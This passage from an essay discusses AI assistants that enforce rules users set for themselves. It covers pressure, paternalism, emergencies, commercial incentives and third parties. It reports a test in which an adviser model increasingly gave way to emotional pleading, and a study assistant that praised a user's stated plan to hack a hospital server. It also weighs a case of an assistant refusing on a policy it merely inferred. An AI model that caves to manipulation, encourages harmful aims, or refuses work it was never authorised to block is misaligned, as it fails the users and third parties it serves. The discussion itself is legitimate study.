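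In the test, Alibaba's language model Qwen3 235B played both the adviser and the user. The user pushed back for ten rounds, played down the difficulties and asked for shortcuts, and a second model judged in each round whether the adviser had begun to favour the user's preference over the user's goal. The odds that it had rose by about 40 per cent with each round, based on the coefficients that Kelley and Riedl report. Giving the adviser a profile of the user made no difference. When the user's arguments drew on their own supposed experiences, family and feelings, the adviser's odds of giving way were about 4.6 times as high as with ordinary arguments.

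The result suggests that if Ruth has authorised a refusal and only a model talking to her enforces it, a moving account of her day may persuade the model to open her inbox when a plain request wouldn't. Developers would do better to implement the refusal as a setting, with overrides she has agreed to, so that it doesn't depend on how well she pleads.

GoalPref-Bench is seriously limited as a measure of respect for people's policies, though, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the goals and preferences, and no real person held them. The scenarios stipulate that the goal is the person's genuine one, so the judge counts every concession against the adviser. But a real person who argued for ten rounds might be revising the goal, in which case the adviser would be wrong to keep resisting. The test also used a single model, and the adviser's instructions asked for a balanced reply that considered both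 the goals and the immediate concerns, which encourages some accommodation.

### Paternalism, and who profits from a lapse

An assistant that resists its user will offend many people, whatever the evidence shows. Ruth is a competent adult, and if she wants her mail and the assistant refuses for her own good, it treats her present judgement as a symptom of something wrong with her.

Bratman's objection to the philosopher Edward McClennen strengthens this complaint. McClennen described resolve as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman objects that the earlier self can't be a party to a bargain, because she won't be around to respond if the later self breaks it. An assistant is still around later and can act for last week's Ruth against tonight's, which gives the earlier Ruth a representative that the later one lacks.

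The reply is that the assistant enforces Ruth's standard, not its own. It has no view about when people should read mail, and it would stop enforcing the rule if she dropped it. Refusing to let her make such an arrangement would also restrict her. Adults already bind themselves by installing blockers or leaving their credit cards at home. A developer who forbade users to do this with an assistant, out of respect for their autonomy, would be deciding for them that they shouldn't.

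This reply covers only what she has authorised. Suppose Idris's assistant infers, perhaps correctly, that he has a policy of rest, and refuses to pass on his acceptance of a Saturday shift. He never asked it to do this, so the refusal would be paternalistic even if he thanked the assistant on Sunday. The reply is also weaker where the rule needs interpreting. If Ruth's sister writes to her work address, somebody has to decide whether that message counts as work, and a developer's opinions about work and family can influence the decision unnoticed. In an unclear case, the safest course is to open the message.

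Ruth must also be able to stop using the assistant. Kirk and colleagues argue that assistants that remember people and act for them are more likely to seem irreplaceable, and that the user's perception of a relationship is what matters psychologically, whatever the system is. After a week, some of Choi's participants compared their assistant to a parent or a mate. A refusal is harder to dismiss when it comes from something a person feels close to than from a locked application, so the formal right to switch the assistant off may give Ruth less freedom to stop than it seems to.

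Opponents of easy compliance, by contrast, argue that an assistant that always opens the inbox isn't neutral if somebody earns money when Ruth reads it. Kirk and colleagues cite a figure that users of the companion platform Character AI reportedly spend four times as long in these conversations as they do with ChatGPT. A company that depends on those hours has good reason to describe a lapse as a free choice. The hospital that calls Idris when his house is empty benefits in the same way. On this view, "we only did what the user asked" is a poor excuse from someone who waited for the moment when the user would ask.

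The charge is sound where the company has caused or timed the lapse. But that doesn't mean a request to break a rule is usually a lapse, or that whoever resists it is on the person's side. Businesses also profit from commitments that people fail to keep. One study in John's comparison looked at American gym members who paid in advance for unlimited visits. Fewer than a quarter went often enough for this to cost less than paying each time, and members lost an average of $600 per membership. A company could profit in the same way by selling Ruth a strict assistant.

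The remedy is to keep the company's income independent of what she decides at midnight. John's penalties went to charity because people in the area distrusted banks and would have doubted that the account was meant to help them save if the bank kept the money. An assistant's developer could likewise charge the same whether or not Ruth keeps her rule. It could also let outsiders inspect how often the assistant complies, reminds and refuses, so they could see whether compliance rose with advertising income.

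### Emergencies and other people

No authorisation should hold in an emergency, but the assistant will seldom be able to verify that an emergency is real. When Ruth says that her colleague is in hospital, it has to decide whether to believe her. Suppose opening the inbox on an ordinary night causes 2 units of harm in lost sleep, and keeping it shut when somebody really needs her causes 100. If *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, opening is better when 100*p* is more than 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 2 per cent. The assistant therefore does better to act on what she says unless she is lying almost every time. It can open the inbox, note what she said, and leave any conversation about it until she is rested.

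An assistant can often meet the need without breaking the rule. If Ruth lets it read her mail, it can tell her that the morning shift has cover, show her only the message about the rota, or send a reply for her. She made the rule to protect her sleep from an inbox full of other people's problems, and the answer to one question would disturb her sleep less than the whole inbox would.

Ruth won't ask for an exception to her rule when an emergency begins with a message she doesn't know about, as some do. She should decide in advance who can reach her after ten and how, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack's artificial agent fixed the conditions for setting a plan aside. An assistant that silently held back a colleague's message because of her rule about work mail would be applying her policy to someone who never agreed to it and might depend on her answer.

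Possible harm to third parties also limits what an assistant should help with. Choi and colleagues found that their assistant would encourage almost any intention a user declared. When someone entered "hacking into a hospital server", the assistant praised them for staying on task, and when they turned to a lesson on ethics, it treated the lesson as a distraction and urged them back. The researchers suggest adding a separate filter for harmful intentions. Such a filter is necessary because people can be as committed to a cruel policy as to a kind one, and an assistant that checks only whether acts match the policy can't tell the two apart.

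Other people may also want a say in the rule. Ruth's husband, tired of the light from her screen, could ask the assistant to stop her reading at night. He has a real interest and may well be right about her sleep, but neither he nor her employer can authorise the assistant to refuse her. He can ask her, and if she agrees and gives the instruction herself, the assistant can act on it. It should not tell him when she asks for an exception.
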